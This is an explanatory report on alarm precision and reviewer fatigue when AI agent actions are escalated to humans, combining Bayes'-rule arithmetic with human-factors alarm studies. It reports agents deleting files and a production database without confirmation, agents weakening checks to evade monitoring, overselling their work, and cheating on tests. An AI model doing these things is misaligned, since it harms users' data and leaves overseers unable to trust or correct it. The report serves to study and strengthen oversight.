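# Alarm precision and reviewer fatigue when uncertain AI agent actions are escalated to humans

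## How an uncertain agent action reaches a human reviewer

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating a browser. A few of its actions may do damage that the user never authorized, and some damage is permanent. One common safeguard is to make the agent pause when it is unsure what an action will do, and let a person decide. Engineers call this escalation, or keeping a human in the loop.

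The weak point of this arrangement is human attention. Harmful actions are rare, so most pauses are false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to respond less, respond later or miss the real case. Hospitals and security teams had this problem with their own alarms long before AI agents existed. For agents, the open questions are how accurate alarms must be for reviewers to keep catching harmful actions, and what to do when alarms can't be that accurate.

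### One action, from proposal to decision

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up disk space. The agent finds a folder that looks unused and proposes a command to delete it.

Before a command runs, the system predicts what the command will do. Some systems use a separate component for this, called a world model. In *SafePred* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a computer, the world model is a language model. It receives the current state of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, a set of safety policies, the most recent steps and the agent's plan. It returns the action's expected short-term and long-term consequences and any policies the action would violate. *SeerGuard* (2026) does something similar on phones, and saves computation by describing what will change instead of drawing the next screen.

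For the folder, the prediction might be that deletion frees 40 gigabytes and affects nothing else. Agents have been badly wrong about the effects of deletions. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing links to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them into live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those in under two minutes. In April 2026 another coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The company's founder, quoted in Farrant's (2026) *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, said the agent did not ask for confirmation. The company later recovered the data. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating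 Guardrails* quotes the agent's explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would touch only the staging environment, a copy for testing. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what happened at the time, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists such "honest mistakes" about how far an action reaches among four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

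A wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look acceptable, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, so the system also needs a number for how far to trust the prediction. The simplest way to get this number is to ask the model. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent must rate from 0 to 1 how much the user's request leaves unspecified, and ask the user if the rating reaches a set threshold. Stated confidence tends to be too high, according to a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which has agents estimate their own chances of success before, during and after a task, also finds that they are overconfident.

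The uncertainty score can also come from disagreement among repeated predictions. The score is high if, for example, half the predictions describe an old backup and half describe a folder that the payroll program reads. This method works less well for actions than for sentences. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, and that the same call may return different results once the environment has changed.

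A developer can also train a separate estimator on signals from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to each word. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, trained a classifier on 14 such signals and tried to identify the runs in which an agent had failed its task. The best result was an AUROC of 0.73, which means that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For single actions, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, report a similar AUROC of 0.71 from word probabilities alone. Both tests cover mistakes in general, and most mistakes are not harmful, so neither number measures how well uncertainty identifies harmful actions.

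The system then compares the score with a threshold, which designers can base on either a chosen probability of success or a budget for escalations. KnowNo, a robot planner described in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), takes the first approach. It calibrates the threshold on example instructions whose correct actions are known, and asks the user whenever the scores leave more than one candidate action. *LEASH* (2026) uses a budget, setting the threshold to escalate a chosen share of tasks, in its case to a stronger model. A budget roughly determines how many flags there will be, but not how many of them matter.

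If the score is over the threshold, the system flags the action and pauses it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls this a human-in-the-loop checkpoint, a point at which execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the whole sequence in a short program. The program replaces any action that plainly breaks a rule with a safe one, and sends a person only the cases it marks as uncertain.

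The reviewer sees a command to delete a folder, a prediction that nothing will break, and perhaps a score. Approving takes a second, but finding out which programs still read the folder may take an hour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or lacks the authority to stop it. Arriving late matters most with deletions, because a person's judgment is most useful before the agent does something it cannot undo.

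### Counting flags and catches

An uncertainty score measures doubt about a prediction, which is only loosely related to the damage an action could cause. If an agent is confident but wrong about the folder, no flag is raised and nobody reviews the action. An agent can also be unsure about a harmless action. The table gives illustrative counts for 10,000 actions that an agent proposes in one working week.

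| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| All actions | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, before anyone considers the flags: 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. *Flag recall* is the share of harmful actions that get a flag, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that get one, 499 of 9,980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flags that concern a harmful action. It is 16 of 515, or about 3%. (In medicine the same quantity goes by the name of positive predictive value.)

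Suppose one reviewer decides all 515 flags and rejects 12 of the 16 harmful actions among them. The *reviewer catch rate*, the share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer stops, is then 75%. The *system catch rate*, the share of all harmful actions stopped by flagging and review together, is 12 of 20, or 60%. *Review load*, the number of flags one reviewer must decide in a given time, is 103 per working day.

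In the table, the detector has a false-positive rate of 5%, yet 97% of its flags are false. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that get flagged (499 of 9,980), not the share of flags that are false (499 of 515). A developer who tracks only the false-positive rate sees a detector that leaves 95% of harmless actions alone. Reviewers see only the flagged actions, so nearly everything they review is harmless.

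Anthropic reports that a classifier screening actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from a sample of only 52. Anthropic gives no base rate, so readers can't calculate the classifier's precision from these figures. At the table's base rate, the classifier would stop about 57 actions in 10,000, and around 40 of those would be harmless. So even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 70% of the blocked actions would be false alarms.

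### How a better detector can stop fewer harmful actions

The safeguard works on a harmful action only if the flag fires and the person then rejects the action. That gives a simple product:

system catch rate = flag recall × reviewer catch rate

With the counts above, 16/20 × 12/16 = 12/20, or 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The 16 cancels, so the formula is exact for any counts, as long as nobody reviews unflagged actions.

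A change that raises one factor may lower the other. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold and recall rises to 95%, or 19 of the 20 harmful actions. More harmless actions now cross the threshold too. If the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20%, there are 1,996 false flags, the reviewer faces about 400 flags a day, and precision drops below 1%. To stop as many harmful actions as before, the reviewer must catch 12 of the 19, or 63%. If the reviewer catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, the system stops 47.5% of harmful actions, down from 60%, even though recall has improved.

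Tests of the detector alone can't show whether reviewers' catch rates really fall like this, how far, or at what precision, because the answers depend on how people behave. Much of the theory of escalation leaves this behavior out. In the standard formulation of "learning to defer", which Lin and colleagues set out, a system hands a case to an expert when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. This rule is better than asking wherever uncertainty is highest, since some cases are as hard for the expert as for the machine. But the expert's error in the formula depends only on the case at hand, so the formula assumes that an expert would judge the same case equally well whether it came first or four-hundredth that day.

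Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed aircraft flight decks and power-plant control rooms as systems in which an automated monitor alerts a human monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that human review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more code.

### Uncertainty flags and blanket prompts

Much of the evidence on people reviewing agents concerns a different mechanism, a prompt that appears before every action of a given type, whether or not there is any doubt about it. Claude Code long worked this way by default, asking for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Because every action of that type gets a prompt, harmful or not, recall and the false-positive rate are both 100%, and precision equals the base rate of harmful actions. If all 10,000 actions in the table triggered a prompt, precision would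 be 0.2% instead of 3%.

There is still a case for blanket prompts, because a rule that every deletion needs approval applies even when an agent is confidently wrong about the folder and raises no uncertainty flag. Lin and colleagues argue similarly for restricting whole classes of irreversible operations, since a coarse but reliable rule may limit the worst harm when the finer confidence scores are inaccurate.

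Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone is poor evidence for it. A perfectly attentive reviewer of the 515 flags in the table would also approve 97% of them, because 97% are harmless. Measuring a catch rate requires showing people known harmful actions and counting how many they reject. Anthropic also did this with 1,053 paid testers, again using blanket prompts.

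Agents also stop without any such rule. On complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says the company trains for this by putting the model in ambiguous situations and reinforcing pausing over assuming. These pauses are closer to uncertainty flags, although the agent is often unsure what the user wants rather than what the action will do.

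Reviewers have little reason to read anything into a prompt they know appears before every command, but a flag that appears only in doubtful cases is informative if enough of those cases turn out to matter. Results from blanket prompts therefore probably overstate how carelessly people would treat a well-targeted flag, though by how much is unknown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that researchers have rarely tested even whether findings about people reviewing an AI's suggestions hold when the AI acts on its own.

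## Why most flags are false when harmful actions are rare

Most flags in the earlier table were false because harmful actions were rare. The agent proposed 499 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a small share of the harmless actions outnumbered a large share of the harmful ones. Flagging actions based on uncertainty lowers precision further, because most actions with unpredictable effects aren't dangerous.

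### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects what a developer can measure about a detector to what a reviewer sees. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for flag recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Of all proposed actions, a share *b* × *r* are harmful and get a flag, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are harmless and get one anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

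precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of harmful actions for each harmless one:

odds that a flagged action is harmful = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

The first fraction is the odds that an action is harmful before considering the flag. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the detector's entire effect on those odds. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by 90, whatever they were. A flagged action is therefore very probably harmful if the initial odds were 1 to 9, but very probably harmless if they were 1 to 9,999. The table shows this detector's results for 100,000 proposed actions.

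| Base rate | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false flags barely changes, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row, but the number of real cases falls tenfold from each row to the next. At a base rate of 0.01%, a reviewer would go through about 112 flags to find one harmful action.

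Better recall does little for precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising recall from 90% to a perfect 100% lifts precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate lifts it to 15%. Developers therefore need to know how low the false-positive rate must be. For a target precision *p*, rearranging the formula gives:

*f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

With 90% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, a precision of 50% requires a false-positive rate of 0.09%, or one false flag in about 1,100 harmless actions. A precision of 10% allows a false-positive rate of 0.81%. If the base rate is 0.01%, both limits are ten times lower. Moving the threshold to meet them usually lowers recall. For example, a second screening stage cut the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier from 8.5% to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

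If an agent improves so that harmful actions fall from 0.1% to 0.01% of what it proposes, and nobody changes the detector, precision drops from 8% to 0.9%. The improvement is still worth having. Out of 100,000 actions, the new agent would carry out 10 harmful ones if its reviewer approved everything. The old agent would carry out the same number even with a perfect reviewer, because the detector would not flag them. But if reviewers become less attentive as real cases become rarer, the harm that gets through falls by less than a factor of ten. The detector's recall may fall too, since the harmful actions that a better agent still proposes are probably less obvious.

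### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security ran into this problem long ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins (a longer version appeared in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*). The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

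Axelsson imagined a small computer site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in 10 records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%. Counting every 10 records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

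With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, this site gets about one false alarm a day. If the software also detects every intrusion, about 66% of alarms are real. At what Axelsson considered a more realistic detection rate of 70%, this precision falls to about 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day. Even with perfect detection, that is 50 false alarms for each real one, a precision of about 2%.

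Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. In the 2000 article, Axelsson compared the required false-positive rate with published test results. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for the imagined site, so between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. Some others, including detectors that match known attack patterns, came close to the requirement, but Axelsson left open whether those results would hold in real use.

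The arithmetic holds for any inputs, but the argument depends on inputs that nobody had measured. Axelsson called the base rates subjective and knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He believed that officers would learn to ignore alarms if most were false, and some research on industrial control rooms supported this.

It also explains why the absence of flags is weak evidence of safety. At Axelsson's site, nearly every event without an alarm is harmless, but nearly every event would be harmless even if the software never raised an alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 99.99% of the actions that the detector in the table above doesn't flag are harmless, compared with 99.9% of all actions.

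Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more activity without a matching increase in attacks. But many harmful agent actions come from the agent itself, so running twice as many agents roughly doubles both harmful and harmless actions. The base rate of harmful actions falls mainly when the agents get better.

### Most mispredictions do no harm

The calculations so far assume a detector built to recognize harmful actions. An uncertainty score measures only doubt about a prediction, and agents mispredict things all the time without hurting anyone. A test that should have passed fails, a search returns nothing, or deleting a folder frees 38 gigabytes instead of 40. For an uncertainty flag, precision is therefore the product of two factors:

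precision = P(misprediction given flag) × P(harm given flagged misprediction)

The first factor is the share of flagged actions whose outcomes the system predicted wrongly. The second is the share of those mispredicted actions that are harmful. Their product equals precision exactly if the system mispredicted every harmful action flagged for uncertainty. That's a reasonable simplification, because when the system correctly predicts damage, it can stop the action without needing an uncertainty score. Any correctly predicted harms that still reach the reviewer through an uncertainty flag would add to precision.

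Suppose the system flags 500 actions as uncertain in a week, and its predictions are wrong for 40% of them, or 200. If 5% of those 200 actions are harmful, the reviewer has to check 500 actions to find 10 worth stopping, and approves the other 490. The flags' precision is 40% for wrong predictions but only 2% (40% × 5%) for harmful actions. An engineer who only compared the flagged predictions with what happened might therefore be pleased with the flags.

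These figures are invented, but the example shows a real limit. If only 5% of flagged mispredictions do harm, even a perfect uncertainty score, one that flags only mispredictions, has a precision of 5%. Better uncertainty estimates raise the share of flags that are mispredictions, but raising the share of those mispredictions that do harm requires information about consequences, such as whether the action can be undone and whose files it touches.

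Confidently wrong predictions also lower recall because they raise no flag, and the worst cases may well be of this kind. Lin and colleagues write that agents' mistakes occur "early, confidently, and irreversibly", in ways that a system-level checker can't catch in time.

The system may also predict an action's effects correctly but be wrong about whether the user authorized them. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwrite of shared code history, but had mistakenly treated something the user said earlier as consent. An uncertainty score that covers only an action's effects would miss such cases too.

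### How well uncertainty scores find agents' errors

The first factor depends on how well a score separates wrong predictions from right ones. Researchers usually report this as an AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Even an AUROC as high as 0.85 gives little information about flags until someone sets a threshold. The table gives a rough conversion. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, which is only approximately true of real scores.

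| AUROC | Share of wrong predictions flagged when 1% of right ones are | Share of right predictions flagged when 90% of wrong ones are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% | 82% |
| 0.73 | 7% | 66% |
| 0.85 | 19% | 43% |
| 0.995 | 91% | 1% |

The detector used earlier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, belongs in the bottom row, and published uncertainty scores for agents belong in the rows above it. The 0.73 that Li, Duan and colleagues reached is among the better results, and it came from scoring runs after they had finished. Suppose a score for single predictions were equally good, and one prediction in ten were wrong. For 40% of flags to fall on wrong predictions, as in the example above, the threshold would have to be so strict that only about 12% of wrong predictions were flagged.

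Timing makes accurate flagging harder, because a flag has to come before the action. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models to state their confidence at every step of long web-research and question-answering tasks. By the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. But no signal they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run or reached 0.70 at the 90% point, and combining the signals didn't help.

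The proposed explanation is that agents often change direction. On one of the benchmarks, agents changed search strategy at least once in 87% of runs, so their early confidence often concerned a line of search they later dropped. This finding applies less directly to single actions. Someone reviewing a deletion needs to know what the deletion will do, which may be clear even when the outcome of the whole task isn't.

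Stated confidence has done even worse on tasks where agents act on behalf of customers. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.485 on simulated airline tasks and 0.523 on retail tasks, which is no better than guessing. The probability the model assigned to its own output did far worse, at 0.205 and 0.301. Small differences in these figures mean little, because the random baseline scored 0.441 and 0.472 in the same test when it should have been near 0.5.

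Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, studied the decision to hand a case to a person more directly. They wrote 400 synthetic cases in which the agent had to answer, ask for a missing fact, decline or escalate. The five models' average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 and was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. Confidence predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.77.

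The researchers also tuned a rule that escalated cases on confidence alone, but it changed none of the models' decisions. The models missed between 32% and 97% of the cases that required escalation, even when they were told to check for uncertainty and that missed escalations were the worse error. A single author decided which cases required escalation. All five models were small, with at most 9.7 billion parameters, and the largest missed the fewest cases, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current agents.

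Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and compared the agents' stated confidence with a baseline that used only the current step number. Stated confidence did not consistently outperform the baseline. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

Finding the right action within a run is a different problem from finding runs that will fail. Li, Duan and colleagues replayed 1,864 runs, intervened at every step except the last, and recorded whether the outcome improved, which gave them about 82,000 alternative endings. The signals that best identified failing runs weren't the ones that best identified the steps where help was useful. For one type of intervention, even the best signal's ranking of steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit of intervening. An escalation system has to choose individual actions,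 so this result is probably more relevant than the 0.73.

Many of the other studies score whole runs because their tasks lack labels for individual steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) gives this reason for comparing uncertainty only with the final outcome on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Benchmarks of task success also don't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. An agent that books no flight gets the same score as one that cancels the wrong customer's flight. The second factor, the share of flagged mispredictions that are harmful, is therefore still a guess.

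### What is known about base rates in deployed agents

Calculating precision requires a base rate, and there seems to be no published figure for the share of a deployed agent's proposed actions that are harmful. Several figures measure something similar, but their numerators and denominators differ.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest sample of individual actions, with 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems made through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, such as running a command. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the calls and judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is the share of calls where lasting harm was possible, and it includes harmless calls, such as most emails to customers. If one irreversible action in 100 were harmful, which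 is only a guess, irreversible harm would make up 0.008% of all actions. Anthropic couldn't tell which calls were simulated, and the sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row.

Anthropic measured its screening classifier's false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It measured misses on 52 dangerous actions from a separate collection of sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic doesn't report how many actions it would have had to search to find those 52, so dividing 52 by 10,000 wouldn't show how often dangerous actions occur.

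Other figures count sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own use. A language model checked each transcript against a detailed rubric, and a second model challenged every case the first marked as severe. A case counted as severe if the misbehavior was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

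In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely evaded monitoring by weakening a check or a review without permission. In 1.8%, it severely oversold its work by misrepresenting how well the work had gone. A reviewer could have stopped many of the evasive actions, but the overselling consisted mostly of false statements to the user, so a flag on proposed actions would rarely apply to it.

Converting such a figure into a base rate per action requires the number of actions in a session. If every session had 100 actions, and each bad session contained one harmful action, then 1.9% of sessions would mean about 0.02% of actions. At that rate, the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision a little under 2%. This estimate depends on both assumptions. Harmful actions may cluster, since an agent that has misunderstood its task can act on the same misunderstanding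 many times. The base rate per action would then be higher than 0.02%.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among those screened by the automatic classifier, the share was 2.4%. Because both figures cover only flagged sessions, they aren't base rates for all sessions.

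These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they resemble precision. They suggest that most flagged sessions did not involve unrequested harm at that level of severity, though some of those may have involved milder harm. They don't measure how often unrequested harm of that severity occurs across all sessions.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained at least one action that Anthropic's classifier had blocked. Some of those blocks were surely false alarms, but we can't tell how many from this figure.

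Catalogues of incidents don't count the total number of actions agents took, so they can't be used to calculate how often harmful actions occur. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Such a list shows that harmful actions happen and what they look like, but its length depends mainly on how much companies disclose.

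### Why test results can't stand in for base rates

Safety tests produce much more precise numbers. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% of runs for the best model to 62.8% for the worst. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This closely resembles the disk-space example, and a reviewer would have wanted to stop the deletion.

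It would still be a mistake to use 0.8% or 62.8% as *b* in Bayes' rule. The tracker counts runs, and each run contains many actions. More importantly, a scenario can measure cheating only if it offers a way to cheat, so the test may include far more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does. The tracker measures how often an agent cheats when it has the opportunity, but the rate in real use also depends on how often opportunities arise, which no one has measured. If an agent cheats at 8% of opportunities and meets one in every 1,000 actions, the base rate is 0.008%, a thousand times lower than the test score.

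Test scores also depend heavily on the design of the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Two earlier audits of the same benchmark found it in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Stricter instructions against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% with no change to the models or the tasks.

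Even in tests that use ordinary tasks, the rate of bad actions depends on what counts as bad. Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, gave agents 93 routine software-setup tasks and found insecure behavior in 21% of runs. That is more than ten times the rate of severe monitor evasion in the SWE-chat sessions, but the study used older models and counted many poor practices that cause no immediate damage as insecure.

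After investigating incidents in which Claude misbehaved while under instructions to carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic wrote that it considered the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right to separate behavior under such instructions from behavior in ordinary use. Test scores are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for checking whether a detector recognizes harmful actions when they occur.

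To find the base rate, a developer has to label a large random sample of the agent's real actions, including unflagged ones. If reviewers label 10,000 random actions and find no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The precision of the detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones could then be anywhere from zero to 2.6%. At a true rate of 0.01%, reviewers would have to label about 100,000 actions to find ten harmful ones.

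## How people respond to alarms that are usually false

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold low because they would rather have many false alarms than miss a real danger. These false alarms can lead to the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people ignore an alarm or respond late because earlier alarms were false. Many experiments, though not all, have found this effect, and it is much weaker when people can easily check whether an alarm is real.

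### When answering an alarm is worth the cost

Ignoring an alarm isn't always a mistake. Suppose that responding costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and that responding to a real alarm prevents harm worth *H*. At a precision of *p*, responding pays on average if

*p* × *H* > *C*

In other words, precision must exceed *C*/*H*. If an engineer's hour-long check of a deletion costs $100 and a harmful deletion costs $50,000, then checking pays at any precision above 0.2%. In the earlier example of 515 flags a week, 16 of them for harmful actions, the company would spend $51,500 on checks to prevent up to $800,000 of damage. But the checks would require about 13 full-time reviewers, and the company in the example had only one.

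If all alarms look alike, the inequality gives the same result for each of them, so a person who can't tell real alarms from false ones should answer either all of them or none. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) set out this reasoning in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, but their experiments show that many people answer only some of the alarms.

### Answering some alarms and skipping others

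In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. About 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

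Matching leads to more wrong decisions than an all-or-none policy. If 75% of alarms are true, answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, and answering a random 25% is right 62.5% of the time.

For safety, the number of real cases caught matters more. If a quarter of alarms are real and a person who can't tell which ones answers a quarter of them, that person will catch about a quarter of the real ones. If a reviewer likewise answered 3% of flags because 3% were real, a system with 80% recall would stop only 2.4% of harmful actions. People reviewing agent actions should do better, since they can read the command instead of choosing at random.

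The alarms in this experiment also differed in urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and matching cockpit sounds. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation the article is based on, Bliss (1993) found that an alarm's importance and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses for both accurate tracking and fast responses. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, responses were mostly fast when precision was 0.39 or higher and mostly slow when it was 0.25. At middle-to-low precision, response times fell into a fast and a slow cluster.

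Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties in the experiment. The slow responses at a precision of 0.25 are weak evidence of inattention, because the payments made it sensible to put the tracking first. A larger penalty for late responses would presumably have led people to switch strategies at a lower precision, so neither 0.39 nor 0.25 is a general limit on human attention.

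### When people can't check an alarm

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarm precision in four experiments with 256 students. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant control room, where an automatic monitor inspected containers and showed either a green light or a red alarm. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

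In every condition, the monitor caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, which raised precision from 0.1 to 0.9. Participants practiced with feedback and then saw the monitor's true record, so they knew how far to trust it. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding to an alarm gained points on average only if precision was above 0.5.

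In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms at a precision of 0.1, and nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. The averages up to 0.5 looked like almost perfect probability matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. The table shows how many participants followed each strategy in the second half. (The split at the three lowest precisions follows from the group sizes in the study's statistical tests.)

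| Precision | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At a precision of 0.5 or less, 16 of 35 participants ignored nearly every alarm. Another 16 answered some of them, usually at a rate higher than the precision. At 0.5, for example, this group answered 66%.

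When alarm precision was below 0.5, ignoring the alarms was the better policy for points because it gave the most correct decisions and left more time for the other task. Participants in the three low-precision conditions completed more chemical orders than the rest. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring the alarms rational but not safe, since a missed problem in a real plant may do far more harm than a false alarm.

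People might also stop responding because there are too many alarms, regardless of how many are false. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models these two causes separately for judges who receive risk predictions. In one model, judges respond less as the algorithm labels more people high-risk, and in another they respond less as its error rate rises.

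The control-room experiment helps to separate the effect of low precision from the effect of frequent alarms. The monitor's error rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers at a precision of 0.1, and about 72 at 0.9. Participants ignored the most alarms in the condition with the fewest, so the number of alarms can't explain the result. With agents, low precision and frequent alarms will usually occur together, because a lower threshold produces more flags and lowers precision.

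### What a quick check changes

The second experiment, with 80 participants, added a button for inspecting the container. A check took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was real, but participants couldn't order chemicals during it.

Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every precision from 0.1 to 0.7, and nobody at 0.1 or 0.3 ignored 90% or more of alarms. At 0.9, participants more often sent the container for rework without checking it.

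Participants made correct decisions on 98% of alarms at a precision of 0.1 and on 95% at 0.3, but only on 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. They did better with the less precise alarms because they checked more of them. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because when nine alarms in ten are false, ignoring all of them is correct 90% of the time. If the 2% of decisions that were wrong were all misses, participants missed a fifth of the real faults, so they caught somewhere between 80% and 100% of them.

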